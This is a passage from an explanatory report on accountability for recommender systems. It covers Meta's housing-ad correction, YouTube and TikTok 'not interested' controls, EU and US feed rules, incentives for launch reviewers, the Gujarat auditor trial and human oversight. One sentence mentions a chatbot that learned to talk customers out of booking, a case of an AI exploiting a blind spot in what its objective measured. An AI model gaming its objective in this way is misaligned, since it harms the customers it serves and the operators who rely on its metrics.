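These figures don't show how much effect the system had, because they include no comparison with housing adverts delivered without it. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but both used totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse also tested the calculation process on synthetic data, which can reveal errors in the method but not in Meta's records of real views.

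Coverage also counts every advert equally, however many people see it. Imana and colleagues examined 32,867 political adverts and found that the largest 19 per cent received 79 per cent of the views. If housing adverts follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81 per cent target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. Imana and colleagues describe this as a loophole in the settlement and do not claim that Meta has used it. They recommend separate targets for small and large advertisers.

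### An independent test of cost and reach

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running 36 pairs of adverts. Only one copy in each pair carried the housing label, which activates the correction. Meta requires the label on real housing adverts, so the researchers used adverts for other things, including golf, a university and a hair product associated with Black women. Each copy ran for a day on a $20 budget, targeting a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex.

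The variance for race was over 10 per cent without the label in all 18 pairs used to measure it, but with the label it was under 10 per cent in all 18 and under 5 per cent in 15. The variance for sex was already under 5 per cent without the label in 15 of 18 pairs. Ali and colleagues had also found little skew by sex in housing adverts. Much of the high coverage for sex in the compliance reports may therefore have existed before the correction.

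The variance figures rely on an estimate because outsiders cannot see the eligible shares. Imana and colleagues estimated those shares by averaging the delivery of the corrected adverts, which assumes that the system works and makes the corrected adverts look closer to the target. The raw delivery figures do not depend on this estimate. The audience for the hair-product advert was 60 to 65 per cent Black without the housing label and 43 or 44 per cent Black with it, close to the average of 42 per cent for all corrected adverts.

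Meta also applies the system voluntarily to job and credit adverts, but it has no legal targets for them. When the researchers gave the hair-product advert a job or credit label, 55 to 60 per cent of its audience was still Black. They tested only one advert with three audiences, but the result suggests that the strength of the correction depends on the target Meta has to meet.

The housing label reduced an advert's average reach by 9.8 per cent and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12 per cent. These are largely the same effect, because both copies had the same budget. For the hair-product advert, both groups compared (Black and white users, or women and men) lost reach in four of six tests. Part of the improvement in equality therefore came from showing the advert to fewer people in the favoured group, without showing it to more people in the other.

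The settlement allows this because it measures variance by views rather than by people reached. In an example from Imana and colleagues, an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no variance if men and women made up equal shares of the eligible audience.

The researchers could switch the correction on only by labelling an advert as housing, so their estimates would include the effects of anything else Meta does to adverts with that label. They also sent the two copies to different people so that the copies wouldn't compete with each other, and the copies may have faced different competing adverts. Repeating each test on three audiences reduces only the second problem.

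The loss of reach was avoidable. Imana and colleagues also split a $20 budget equally between separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most comparisons, these campaigns reached more people in each group than ads run with Meta's correction, at a lower cost per person. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal numbers of views, and advertisers usually don't know the race of their audience. The settlement also bars Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options based on protected characteristics, though Meta could split the budget for them. Splitting the budget doesn't change the auction formula, so a platform can improve an outcome without changing its ranking objective if it uses demographic data to control how it spends the budget.

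### Different stages, different measures

The audits do not directly compare withholding data with correcting outcomes. Special Ad Audiences helped determine who was eligible to see an advert, while the Variance Reduction System adjusts delivery among eligible people and measures it against the makeup of that group. If an audience tool produced an eligible audience that was 88 per cent male, an advert with 88 per cent of its views from men would have no variance. The new system would not have corrected the skew that Sapiezynski and colleagues found, so it mattered that Meta also stopped using the old tool for housing adverts.

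None of these researchers tested a delivery model before and after Meta removed demographic inputs from it, so the audits do not show how much withholding those inputs changes delivery itself. The two remedies were also several years apart. Sapiezynski and colleagues measured the composition of audiences built from extreme lists, while Imana and colleagues measured differences from an estimated baseline, so comparing their percentages would not show which remedy was stronger.

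The correction also benefited from measurements that would be hard to get for compulsive use or polarization. Meta could count an advert's views by group while it was running, compare them with an agreed standard, and adjust the next bid. A platform has no comparable running count of sessions that users regret, and affective polarization is measured through surveys of people's feelings, not from a record of which posts they saw.

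## User controls and legal limits on data: audits and regulators' findings

Meta could correct its housing adverts because it could count who saw them. A platform depends more on its users to learn which videos distress them or keep them up at night, and many platforms offer a "not interested" button. The EU gives users a right to a feed that isn't based on profiling, and New York and California have passed laws against profiling children to rank their feeds. A platform can offer the button and comply with these laws while still judging its recommender by time spent.

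### How a "not interested" click reaches the ranking

A "not interested" click can filter out the rejected video and perhaps others from the same account. It can also become part of the user's history, which the predictors use as an input. The click can also be a training example for a model that predicts further "not interested" clicks, and a high prediction lowers a post's score, as p₃ does in Explore's formula.

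The filter is reliable but narrow. Whether the user sees fewer videos *like* the rejected one depends on how the click fares against everything else in the formula. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform uses

Score = expected seconds watched − 200 × P(not interested).

A user typically watches dieting videos for 30 seconds, and the model predicts a 0.5 per cent chance that they will reject the next one. With a weight of 200 on rejection, that video scores 30 − 1 = 29. The user then rejects several, and the predicted chance rises to 5 per cent, so the next dieting video scores 30 − 10 = 20. A cooking video that the user would watch for 15 seconds and almost never reject scores 15, so the dieting video still comes first. The platform would have to raise the weight above 300 to reverse the order.

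People rarely give negative feedback, so its predicted probability is small and affects the ranking noticeably only if it has a large weight. Twitter's 2023 documentation gave predicted negative feedback a weight of −74, compared with 0.5 for a like. Engineers originally set the weights so that each term contributed about equally on average, then adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics.

Watch time is also far more plentiful, because every video produces some. Someone who watches a distressing video for twenty seconds and then rejects it gives the system evidence of interest as well as an objection. If they watch the next one without pressing anything, the system gets only evidence of interest.

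### Two audits of YouTube

Ricks and McCrosky's *Does This Button Work?*, published in 2022 by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's user controls. About 22,700 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to videos. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to groups, and the button sent YouTube a different signal in each group, except in the control group, where it sent none. They then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the ones a volunteer had rejected. Research assistants judged the similarity of more than 40,000 pairs of videos, and a model trained on their judgements assessed the rest of the 568 million recommendations.

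| Signal sent to YouTube | Fall in similar recommendations, relative to the control group |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

The two strongest controls were filtering out a single source and deleting videos from the watch history, which lets users limit the input data themselves. Deleting a video worked more than twice as well as telling YouTube that it was unwelcome. This fits the arithmetic above, because deletion removes evidence of interest that an objection would have to outweigh. Even so, most unwanted recommendations still appeared whichever control was used.

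YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't block whole topics, because blocking them could create echo chambers. That reasoning is fair for someone who disliked one football clip and still wants to see others, but it is less convincing for someone trying to avoid videos about self-harm.

A second audit found that the same button worked well on the homepage. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), Liu, Wu and Resnick used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove it from their recommendations. Repeatedly clicking "not interested" removed 88 per cent of the topic's homepage recommendations on average, more than any other method. No method had much effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. In an accompanying survey of 300 American adults, 44 per cent did not know that the button existed.

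The gap between 11 and 88 per cent is partly due to the two audits measuring different things. But once the automated accounts started objecting to a topic, they also did so consistently and stopped watching it, which people find hard. Mozilla's volunteers could reject a video and then linger on a similar one. If this difference in behaviour explains much of the gap, "not interested" works better for people who have already lost interest than for those who keep watching videos they wish they didn't. Both audits are several years old, and YouTube may have changed how it treats the button.

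### The Commission's findings on TikTok

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their design creates and to take effective measures against them. NDTV Profit reports that the European Commission opened an investigation of TikTok under the DSA in February 2024. In 2026, the Commission issued two sets of preliminary findings about TikTok's feed.

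The February findings concerned compulsive use. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission objects to TikTok's neglect of warning signs, such as minors' use at night, and to its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. The Commission considered TikTok's time-management tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them, and it doubted the parental controls because parents need time and skill to set them up. It relied on TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, the scientific literature, and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), the Commission had still not published the findings a month later, so outsiders could judge them only from a press release.

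TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", The Journal reports, and promised to challenge them by every available means. It also argued that experts do not agree on a single way to regulate screen time. According to Euronews (2026), the company pointed to its time limits, prompts to close the app at night, and badges for users who keep to their limits.

On 6 November the European Commission issued preliminary findings about what TikTok shows people, having earlier focused on how long they watch. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which a person who engages with videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them. Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană constată preliminar că feed-ul „For You” al TikTok încalcă prevederile*, a detailed Romanian account of the press release,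 gives the main criticism of the controls, which is that pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed because the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of a user's choice to see less of something. TikTok's efforts to diversify the feed also did too little to reduce repetition.

Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, describes a briefing in which officials gave more detail. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system design specialists. They deliberately chose material that was legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, which may be harmless alone but damaging when hundreds appear in a row. They said that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" option stopped working after a while.

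This is direct evidence about a current system from investigators who could demand internal documents, but it is hard to check. The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, and its public statements don't give the number of similar videos an account received before and after using a control. The statements therefore support the claim that the controls are weak but don't show how weak. The Commission bases its case for harm to mental health on existing research and expert interviews, and the public accounts describe no experiment that changed the feed and measured how users felt.

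TikTok rejected these findings too, saying that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements and that users have direct control over what they see. Neither set of findings is a final decision. TikTok can inspect the evidence and reply, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. It could then fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok could avoid a fine by offering changes that the Commission accepts, according to Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că își atrage utilizatorii în „găuri de iepure”*. The company settled an earlier DSA case, on advertising transparency, by making commitments.

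### What TikTok measures

TikTok's own risk assessment is a better guide to why weak controls can persist. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the 2025 edition, in which TikTok acknowledges that a feed fitted to past engagement may narrow what people see and that repetition may harm them even when every video complies with its rules. TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, which avoid recommending similar videos in a row on certain themes.

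The assessment does not specify how much repetition the models allow. TikTok rates the remaining risk as medium, based partly on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion deals with videos that do not break the rules, so removal figures do not show whether someone is still getting a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok judges its user controls by how many people adopt them, which also does not show whether the feed changes.

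TikTok may already have much better data. Martin recounts a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which found that the company had kept about 10 per cent of users in a control group that didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. One of them was a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A single case can't establish whether the changes would have helped him. But if TikTok chose the group at random, as companies usually do in such tests, it could compare the two groups to calculate how much dispersion reduces repetition.

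### What the proposed remedies would change

The Commission's proposals would change different parts of the system. Several would change only what users can see or press in the interface, and the recommender would score videos as before.

| Proposal | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| Switch off infinite scroll after a time, and impose effective breaks, including at night | Interface |
| Make user controls easier to find and use | Interface |
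| Diversify the feed more effectively | Content filter, if applied outside the formula |
| Give "not interested" more weight than viewing time | Objective |
| Rely more on users' explicit preferences | Objective, if they enter the formula or its targets; input, if they only inform existing predictions |
| Stop using viewing time as an indicator | Input, if TikTok deletes only past viewing; objective, if it drops expected viewing from the formula |
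| Test the algorithm regularly | None directly, though the results could inform launch review |

The ambiguity about viewing time matters most, because deleting viewing histories would leave the reward for expected playtime in place. Officials told journalists they wanted recommendations to follow what users say they want, which suggests they mean to end that reward too.

Even that would leave the company metric alone, and someone who likes and shares videos about extreme dieting would still get more of them.

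An effective break at midnight interrupts a session whatever the ranking formula rewards, so for compulsive use, an interface change could achieve more than a modest change to the formula. But viewers could scroll past the reminders in the Chinese sleep campaign, and late-night use rose. A break that users can dismiss with one tap may do little more than TikTok's present tools.

### A feed without a profile

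Article 38 of the DSA requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their interests or behaviour. The article therefore limits the data a recommender can use, and only for people who choose that version. The platform still decides what that version maximises.

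When TikTok introduced its non-profiling feed in 2023, it said the feed would show videos popular in the user's area and around the world. Popularity is a measure of engagement, so the feed no longer uses data about the individual but still pursues much of the old engagement goal, as Alibaba's recommender did when it fell back on bestsellers. A chronological feed also satisfies Article 38 but drops that goal, so users of two "non-profiling" feeds can have very different experiences.

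Hardly anyone uses TikTok's option. An EU official put the share at 0.2 per cent of users, according to Mediafax and Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), both citing *Politico*. At that rate, even a feed that halved each user's exposure to distressing videos would lower the average across the platform by only about 0.1 per cent, if those who switched were typical. But they may well be people who already monitor their own habits closely.

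The figure may mean that people prefer the personalised feed, which would fit the sharp fall in use on TipTop when posts became random. But take-up also depends on how a platform presents the choice, and it is a poor measure of what people want if the option keeps switching itself off. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta in a case brought by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group. Facebook and Instagram had made their non-profiling feeds hard to reach and returned users to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find in the Netherlands and to keep a user's choice in place. Meta said it would appeal.

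The 0.2 per cent figure measures take-up, not the feed's effect on the people who choose it. Comparing those people with other users wouldn't isolate this effect, because people who seek out a non-profiling feed differ from those who don't. A platform could measure the effect by inviting a random group of users to try the option and comparing everyone it invited with everyone it didn't. The experiments with chronological feeds come closest to this, but they also removed the ranking goal.

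### Bans on profiled feeds for children

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both signed in 2024, prohibit platforms from giving a minor an "addictive feed" unless a parent consents. Both laws define such a feed by whether the platform selects or orders other users' posts using information associated with the user or the user's device, not by how much people use it or what it maximises. Exceptions include posts from accounts that the user has chosen to follow.

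The definitions cover a user's earlier interactions with other people's posts as well as stored profiles. They would therefore include Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender, which inferred a user's politics from a few clicks in the current session. A list of the country's most-watched videos would fall outside the definitions, even if the company chose it to keep children watching.

This kind of restriction addresses the harm in the Commission's November findings better than the harm in its February findings. To build a rabbit hole for one person, a recommender needs data on what that person lingers on. Without those data, it can't identify the teenager who watches every dieting video. This matches the case in the two-round example where hiding the user's leaning removed the recommender's gain from showing the polarising post. But a popular feed can still be hard to stop using, and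 a teenager who follows twenty dieting accounts can still fill a feed with their posts.

Neither law's status was settled by the end of 2025. New York's attorney general published draft rules in September 2025, and the state's restrictions take effect 180 days after she issues final ones. California's law initially covers only users whom a platform knows to be minors; from January 2027 platforms must also take reasonable steps to establish users' ages. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, challenged the California law as a restriction on speech. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, largely upheld a lower court's refusal to block the law, including its limits on feeds, but blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default.

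The court held that whether the constitution protects personalised ranking as speech could differ from one platform to another, so individual companies would have to bring their own claims. Google, Meta and TikTok did so that November. The outcomes could depend on the ranking goal, since a feed that expresses a company's editorial judgement has a stronger claim to protection than one that only responds to what users do.

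According to Martin, the EU's proposed KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals when they recommend content to children, and officials said that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. The provision could require a change of objective, but that change could be very small, because a company that added a survey term with a tiny weight would no longer rely solely on engagement.

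### The privacy case

Someone may object to a company recording every pause over a video even if the record makes their feed more enjoyable. They may not want the company to infer their health or politics from it, pass it to others, or store it where it could be stolen. These objections don't depend on whether withholding the data would make people less polarised or help them get to bed earlier.

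EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice said that personalised content was useful to users but did not appear necessary for providing a social network. Regulators can fine companies for breaking data rules without proof that their feeds are harmful. NDTV Profit reports that the EU fined TikTok's owner, ByteDance, €345 million in 2023 over its handling of children's data and €530 million in 2025 for illegally sending users' data to China.

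By this standard, Article 38 achieves less than its name suggests. It governs whether the recommender uses a profile, so a platform can offer a non-profiling feed and still record viewing for other purposes, subject to data protection law. Deleting the records would protect privacy better, but it would make it harder for the platform to detect a rabbit hole or a compulsive habit, since both show up only in an individual's history.

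### Long-term value and the metrics behind it

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, published Moehring and colleagues' *Better Feeds* as an alternative to laws of this kind. *Better Feeds* objects mainly that these laws treat personalisation as the problem. A profile can help a recommender find videos that someone will be glad to have watched as well as ones that will keep them up late, and a ban removes both uses. Chronological feeds are also flawed, because they reward accounts that post constantly. A company barred from personalising can still rank by engagement.

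Moehring and colleagues instead want platforms to optimise for long-term user value, meaning outcomes that match people's considered, forward-looking preferences. Platforms would offer a feed built for this, make it the default for minors, and disclose the data and weights that their recommenders use. They would also exempt some users from design changes for a year or more, and comparing this group with everyone else would reveal slow effects that a two-week test misses. Independent auditors would check the results.

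A company has to choose a measure of long-term value, and it may choose a convenient one, such as retention. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, retention can remain steady while users benefit less and less. Long comparisons would help only if they included a measure other than usage, such as whether people were satisfied with how they had spent their time.

For this reason, another of the institute's proposals may matter more than it seems to, though it looks technical. It would require platforms to disclose the metrics they use to judge the product teams that work on recommenders. A company could publish a formula full of survey terms and still promote the engineers who raised daily use. Disclosure wouldn't prevent this, but it would let regulators see whether the people responsible for the formula had a reason to make those terms count.

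## Reviewers judged by the metric they review: a model and a randomised trial

The metrics that a company uses to judge its staff also affect which changes launch reviewers approve, as a simple model shows. Suppose that engineers could make four changes to a recommender, with these invented effects in points:

| Change | Engagement | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 |
| B | +2 | +4 |
| C | −1 | −5 |
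| D | +1 | −1 |

The model assumes that the effects add up, though real changes can interact.

Suppose two reviewers see the same proposals and the same data. The company judges one by engagement, and that reviewer approves A, B and D, which raises engagement by 6 points and harm by 4. The other weighs engagement and harm equally, and so approves any change that adds more to engagement than to harm. These changes are A, C and D, which together raise engagement by 3 points and reduce harm by 5.

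Now suppose that the reviewer can only veto harmful changes, and that product teams submit only changes that raise engagement. The reviewer rejects A and B and approves only D, which raises engagement by 1 point and reduces harm by 1 point. C would have reduced harm far more, but no team submits it because no team gains by proposing it.

This reviewer also applies a stricter rule, so the comparison mixes two differences. The third row of the next table separates them. If a reviewer weighs both effects equally but never sees C, they approve A and D, and harm stays the same instead of falling by 5.

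| Reviewer | Approves | Engagement | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers for engagement alone | A, B, D | +6 | +4 |
| Weighs both equally | A, C, D | +3 | −5 |
| Weighs both equally, but sees only changes that raise engagement | A, D | +4 | 0 |
| Vetoes harmful changes, and sees only changes that raise engagement | D | +1 | −1 |
| As in the previous row, but the harm metric misses B's harm | B, D | +3 | +3 |

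In the last row, B might keep people watching late at night on a platform that measures harm only by how often users report posts. The reviewer is independent and conscientious, yet harm rises nearly as much as under the reviewer who is judged on engagement. What a reviewer can achieve therefore depends on what the company rewards them for, what they can measure, and whether they can propose changes as well as reject them.

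A limit on total harm can partly replace the power to propose. Suppose teams may release any combination of changes that does not raise harm overall. Without C, the most engagement they can gain is +4, by releasing A and D. With C, they can release all four changes, which raises engagement by 5 and lowers harm by 1. Teams that care only about engagement then have a reason to propose C, because it lets them release B. But if the metric doesn't count B's harm, they can release A, B and D with a measured harm of zero, so they no longer need C.

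### Why measurement errors let harmful changes through

Even if the metric is right on average, errors in measuring harm do not cancel out among the changes that pass review, because the review selects changes partly by those errors.

Suppose that teams submit a hundred changes, each of which truly adds 2 points of engagement and 4 of harm. The metric correctly scores the harm of 80 changes at 4, but scores ten at 7 and another ten at 1, so its average is right. A reviewer who weighs engagement and harm equally approves the ten scored at 1 and rejects the other 90. The company therefore records 10 points of added harm from the launches, when the true figure is 40. The overestimates don't offset this error, because the reviewer would have rejected those changes even with accurate scores.

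If the errors are random, a second test of the approved changes will expose them. A lasting blind spot is worse because teams can learn to exploit it, even without meaning to. When changes like B keep passing, engineers build more of them, and a growing share of proposals falls in the blind spot. An automated search for ranking weights, like the one Meta runs for Explore, can find such changes faster, because unmeasured harm does not count against any combination it tries. Williams and colleagues' chatbot found a similar blind spot when it learned to talk customers out of booking.

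### Rewarding one task among several

A company that cares about harm might still judge its reviewers by engagement because engagement is easier to count. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why this can backfire, using a model of a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer cannot measure well. Their leading example is a school that pays teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers may then spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity or creative thinking. Some may also manipulate the scores, like the South Carolina teacher who gave her pupils answers to a statewide test.

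Suppose that a worker divides their effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and receives a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate *a* for measured results. In simplified notation, the best rate for the employer is

a = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + R).

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The worker takes k units of effort away from the unmeasured task for each extra unit on the measured one. R grows with the random error in the measure and with the worker's dislike of an uncertain income.

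A launch reviewer's measured task might be preparing changes that raise engagement for release, and the unmeasured task might be looking for harm. Suppose each extra hour spent on preparing changes takes half an hour from looking for harm, and an hour spent looking for harm is worth three times as much to the company. The numerator is then 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so the company should not pay any bonus for engagement, however accurately it can measure engagement.

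In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a builder who can shift effort freely between finishing on time and working carefully. The homeowner can check whether the job is finished on time but can't measure care, without which the job is worthless. Any bonus for finishing on time would draw all the builder's effort away from care. The proof assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. That seems plausible for salaried reviewers, provided their promotion doesn't depend on engagement either.

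In the model, it also helps to divide jobs by how easy they are to measure, with one worker getting strong incentives for tasks with clear results and another getting weak incentives for the rest. A platform could reward engineers for engagement and give the search for harm to people whose pay doesn't depend on engagement. But Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that some tasks can't be separated, as when one factory worker controls both the speed and the quality of production. Engineers who change the ranking likewise still affect both engagement and harm.

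When an employer can't measure performance well, an outright ban may work better than a bonus. Many offices ban personal phone calls, for example, because a ban is easier to enforce than a rule that limits them to 2 per cent of working hours. A platform could ban night-time notifications to minors instead of asking reviewers to weigh each new version. The ban would block some harmless changes, but it wouldn't depend on a reviewer's estimate of harm.

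All of this advice is for an employer who wants both tasks done. A company that cares only about engagement is not making a mistake by its own standards when it rewards reviewers for engagement, so someone outside the company would have to change the incentives.

### Auditors paid by the plants they inspect

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a change of this kind. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits, based on three visits by a certified auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules let the state regulator strike off auditors for false reports and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and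 colleagues, 2013) estimates that a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. So auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers picked the auditor at random, and a central fund paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings during unannounced visits called back-checks, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

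Towards the end of the trial, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The back-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. The false readings clustered just under the limit, where they would attract little attention:

| Particulate readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
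|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed the plant to be within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80 per cent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than under the old one. This is the strongest evidence that incentives caused the false reports, because replacing dishonest firms with honest ones can't explain a difference within the same firm.

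Plants also cut their pollution under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The size of the overall effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11, although they give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

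The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. These plants also had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit.

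Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because back-checks alone would leave auditors anxious to be rehired by the plant, and a higher fee alone would give them no reason to do more work. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers introduced it for every auditor in the new system at once, so this evidence is weaker than the randomised comparison.

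### From factories to feeds

The finding about audit firms is the most likely to carry over to recommenders. It suggests that a platform would gain more from changing whom its reviewers depend on than from finding more principled reviewers. The platform could draw reviewers at random from a pool outside the product team and pay them from a budget the team does not control. For a random fifth of launches, it could also measure harm again several months later, comparing users who received the change with a group who had not, and reward reviewers whose forecasts proved accurate.

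Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical scheme in which the employer secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. In a launch review, the company could resubmit an old change it already knows is harmful and see whether the reviewers catch it.

A central fund makes reviewers less independent when the company runs it. In Gujarat, the money came from outside the plants, and the reports went to a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. Reviewers paid from a platform's own fund would still answer to executives responsible for engagement. An outside reviewer such as Guidehouse, which checks Meta's housing adverts, is closer to the Gujarat model, but Meta proposed the firm.

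Back-checks would also be less informative for a recommender. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets as the auditors, with the same technology, so a large gap suggested a false report. A launch reviewer may be honest and still not know how much harm a change does. If the company counts only user reports, a second team that repeats the count will get the same answer and miss the same late-night viewing. Back-checks can expose dishonesty and random error, but finding harm that the metric leaves out requires a different measure, such as a survey about regretted time. Pollution readings could also be compared with legal limits, and no such limits exist for hostile posts or hours of regretted use.

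The auditors in Gujarat could recommend improvements but not carry them out. The owners cut pollution because honest reports exposed them to penalties, much as the limit on total harm gave product teams a reason to propose C. Reviewers may therefore not need the power to redesign a recommender if the people who have that power are penalised for the harm. But plants only slightly over the pollution limit faced mild penalties and changed little, so honest review of a recommender might also achieve little unless harmful launches bring serious penalties.

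### The debate over human oversight

Many laws and guidelines rely on people to supervise automated systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to guard against dangers that remain after technical measures. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) collect the arguments for human oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. People may be better than software at judging unusual cases and considering ethics, and operators have caught errors by automated systems in documented cases. In some classification tasks, people and software have done better together when a person chose from the software's short list of likely answers.

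Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of algorithms and objected that there was little evidence that people could do what the policies asked of them (Green, 2021). People tend to accept a system's output instead of looking for information themselves, and they sometimes override it when it is right. Green also argued that a nominal human overseer can make a flawed system look legitimate and help agencies and their suppliers avoid accountability. He would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan democratically.

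Green wrote about government, but he has made a similar point about a private service. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports his view that people who review Google's decisions to ban Gmail accounts have many cases and little time for each.

Much of this disagreement is about whether oversight fails because people are bad at it or because organisations give them bad conditions. The Gujarat trial supports the second explanation, at least for reporting facts that an auditor can measure. It's less relevant to whether people can spot a subtle error in a prediction. The two sides are closer than they look, since Green demands evidence but would accept any form of oversight that passed a proper test.

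Sterz and colleagues propose conditions for effective oversight that closely match the launch-review example. Overseers need the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay focused on the task), and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer with a veto over a list that someone else has already filtered has some power, but can't use it to obtain C.

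Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, where people correct single outputs, from systemic oversight, where they study overall results and redesign or retrain the system. Item review resembles real-time oversight, and launch review resembles systemic oversight. Green's worry about overworked reviewers applies most directly to item review, because launch reviewers make fewer decisions and usually have experimental data. His worry about false legitimacy may apply more strongly to launch review, because a company can point to a review board that approved every change even if the board saw only changes that raised engagement. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

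Experimental evidence suggests that overseers notice when they lack those means. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of drone oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those with one. The result is about how people saw their role, so it doesn't show that a real choice would have made them better at preventing crashes.

There is much less evidence about overseers' incentives. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports that empirical work on supporting overseers has concentrated on technology and on cognitive matters, such as keeping track of a situation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that most oversight research is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks, and that studies of real settings are only beginning. A trial like Gujarat's would be feasible for launch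 review, since large platforms make many release decisions and already run randomised tests. Until a company runs one, the most direct evidence comes from records of particular decisions, including some at Facebook and OpenAI.

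## Company records of human review

Companies rarely publish what happens in their launch reviews. The fullest record comes from Facebook, because Frances Haugen, a former member of its Civic Integrity team, shared more than 1,300 internal documents. Members of Congress and journalists obtained redacted copies in autumn 2021. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues later published many of them in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, with help from a panel of outside experts.

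These documents are good evidence about particular decisions, because staff wrote them for colleagues at the time. They can't show how often reviewers were overruled, because Haugen chose which documents to share, reporters chose which to write about, and a bad launch that reviewers stopped would be less newsworthy. The Christian Science Monitor's *Does Facebook reward outrage* quotes Mark Zuckerberg's complaint of "a coordinated effort to selectively use leaked documents". Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects more narrowly that *The Washington Post*'s article soon concentrated on the angry reaction, although Facebook had given extra weight to all five new emoji reactions.

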